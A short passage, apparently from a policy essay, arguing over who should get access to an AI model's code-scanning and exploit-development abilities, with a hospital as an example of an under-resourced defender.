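That trade-off is much smaller when users receive only findings about their own code and can't prompt the model. Anthropic already lets Claude Enterprise customers use Mythos 5 on those terms, so it is hard to justify limiting basic scanning to a small group. The case for restricting exploit development is stronger, because an attacker with one stolen account could do far more harm.

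Some defenders are still left out because they lack the money or the staff. The hospital may be unable to afford an Enterprise plan, or may have nobody who can judge a finding. It benefits when the maker of its patient-record software finds and fixes a flaw, as long as the hospital installs the update. But it has to find the flaws in the scripts its own staff wrote to connect that software to the laboratory.
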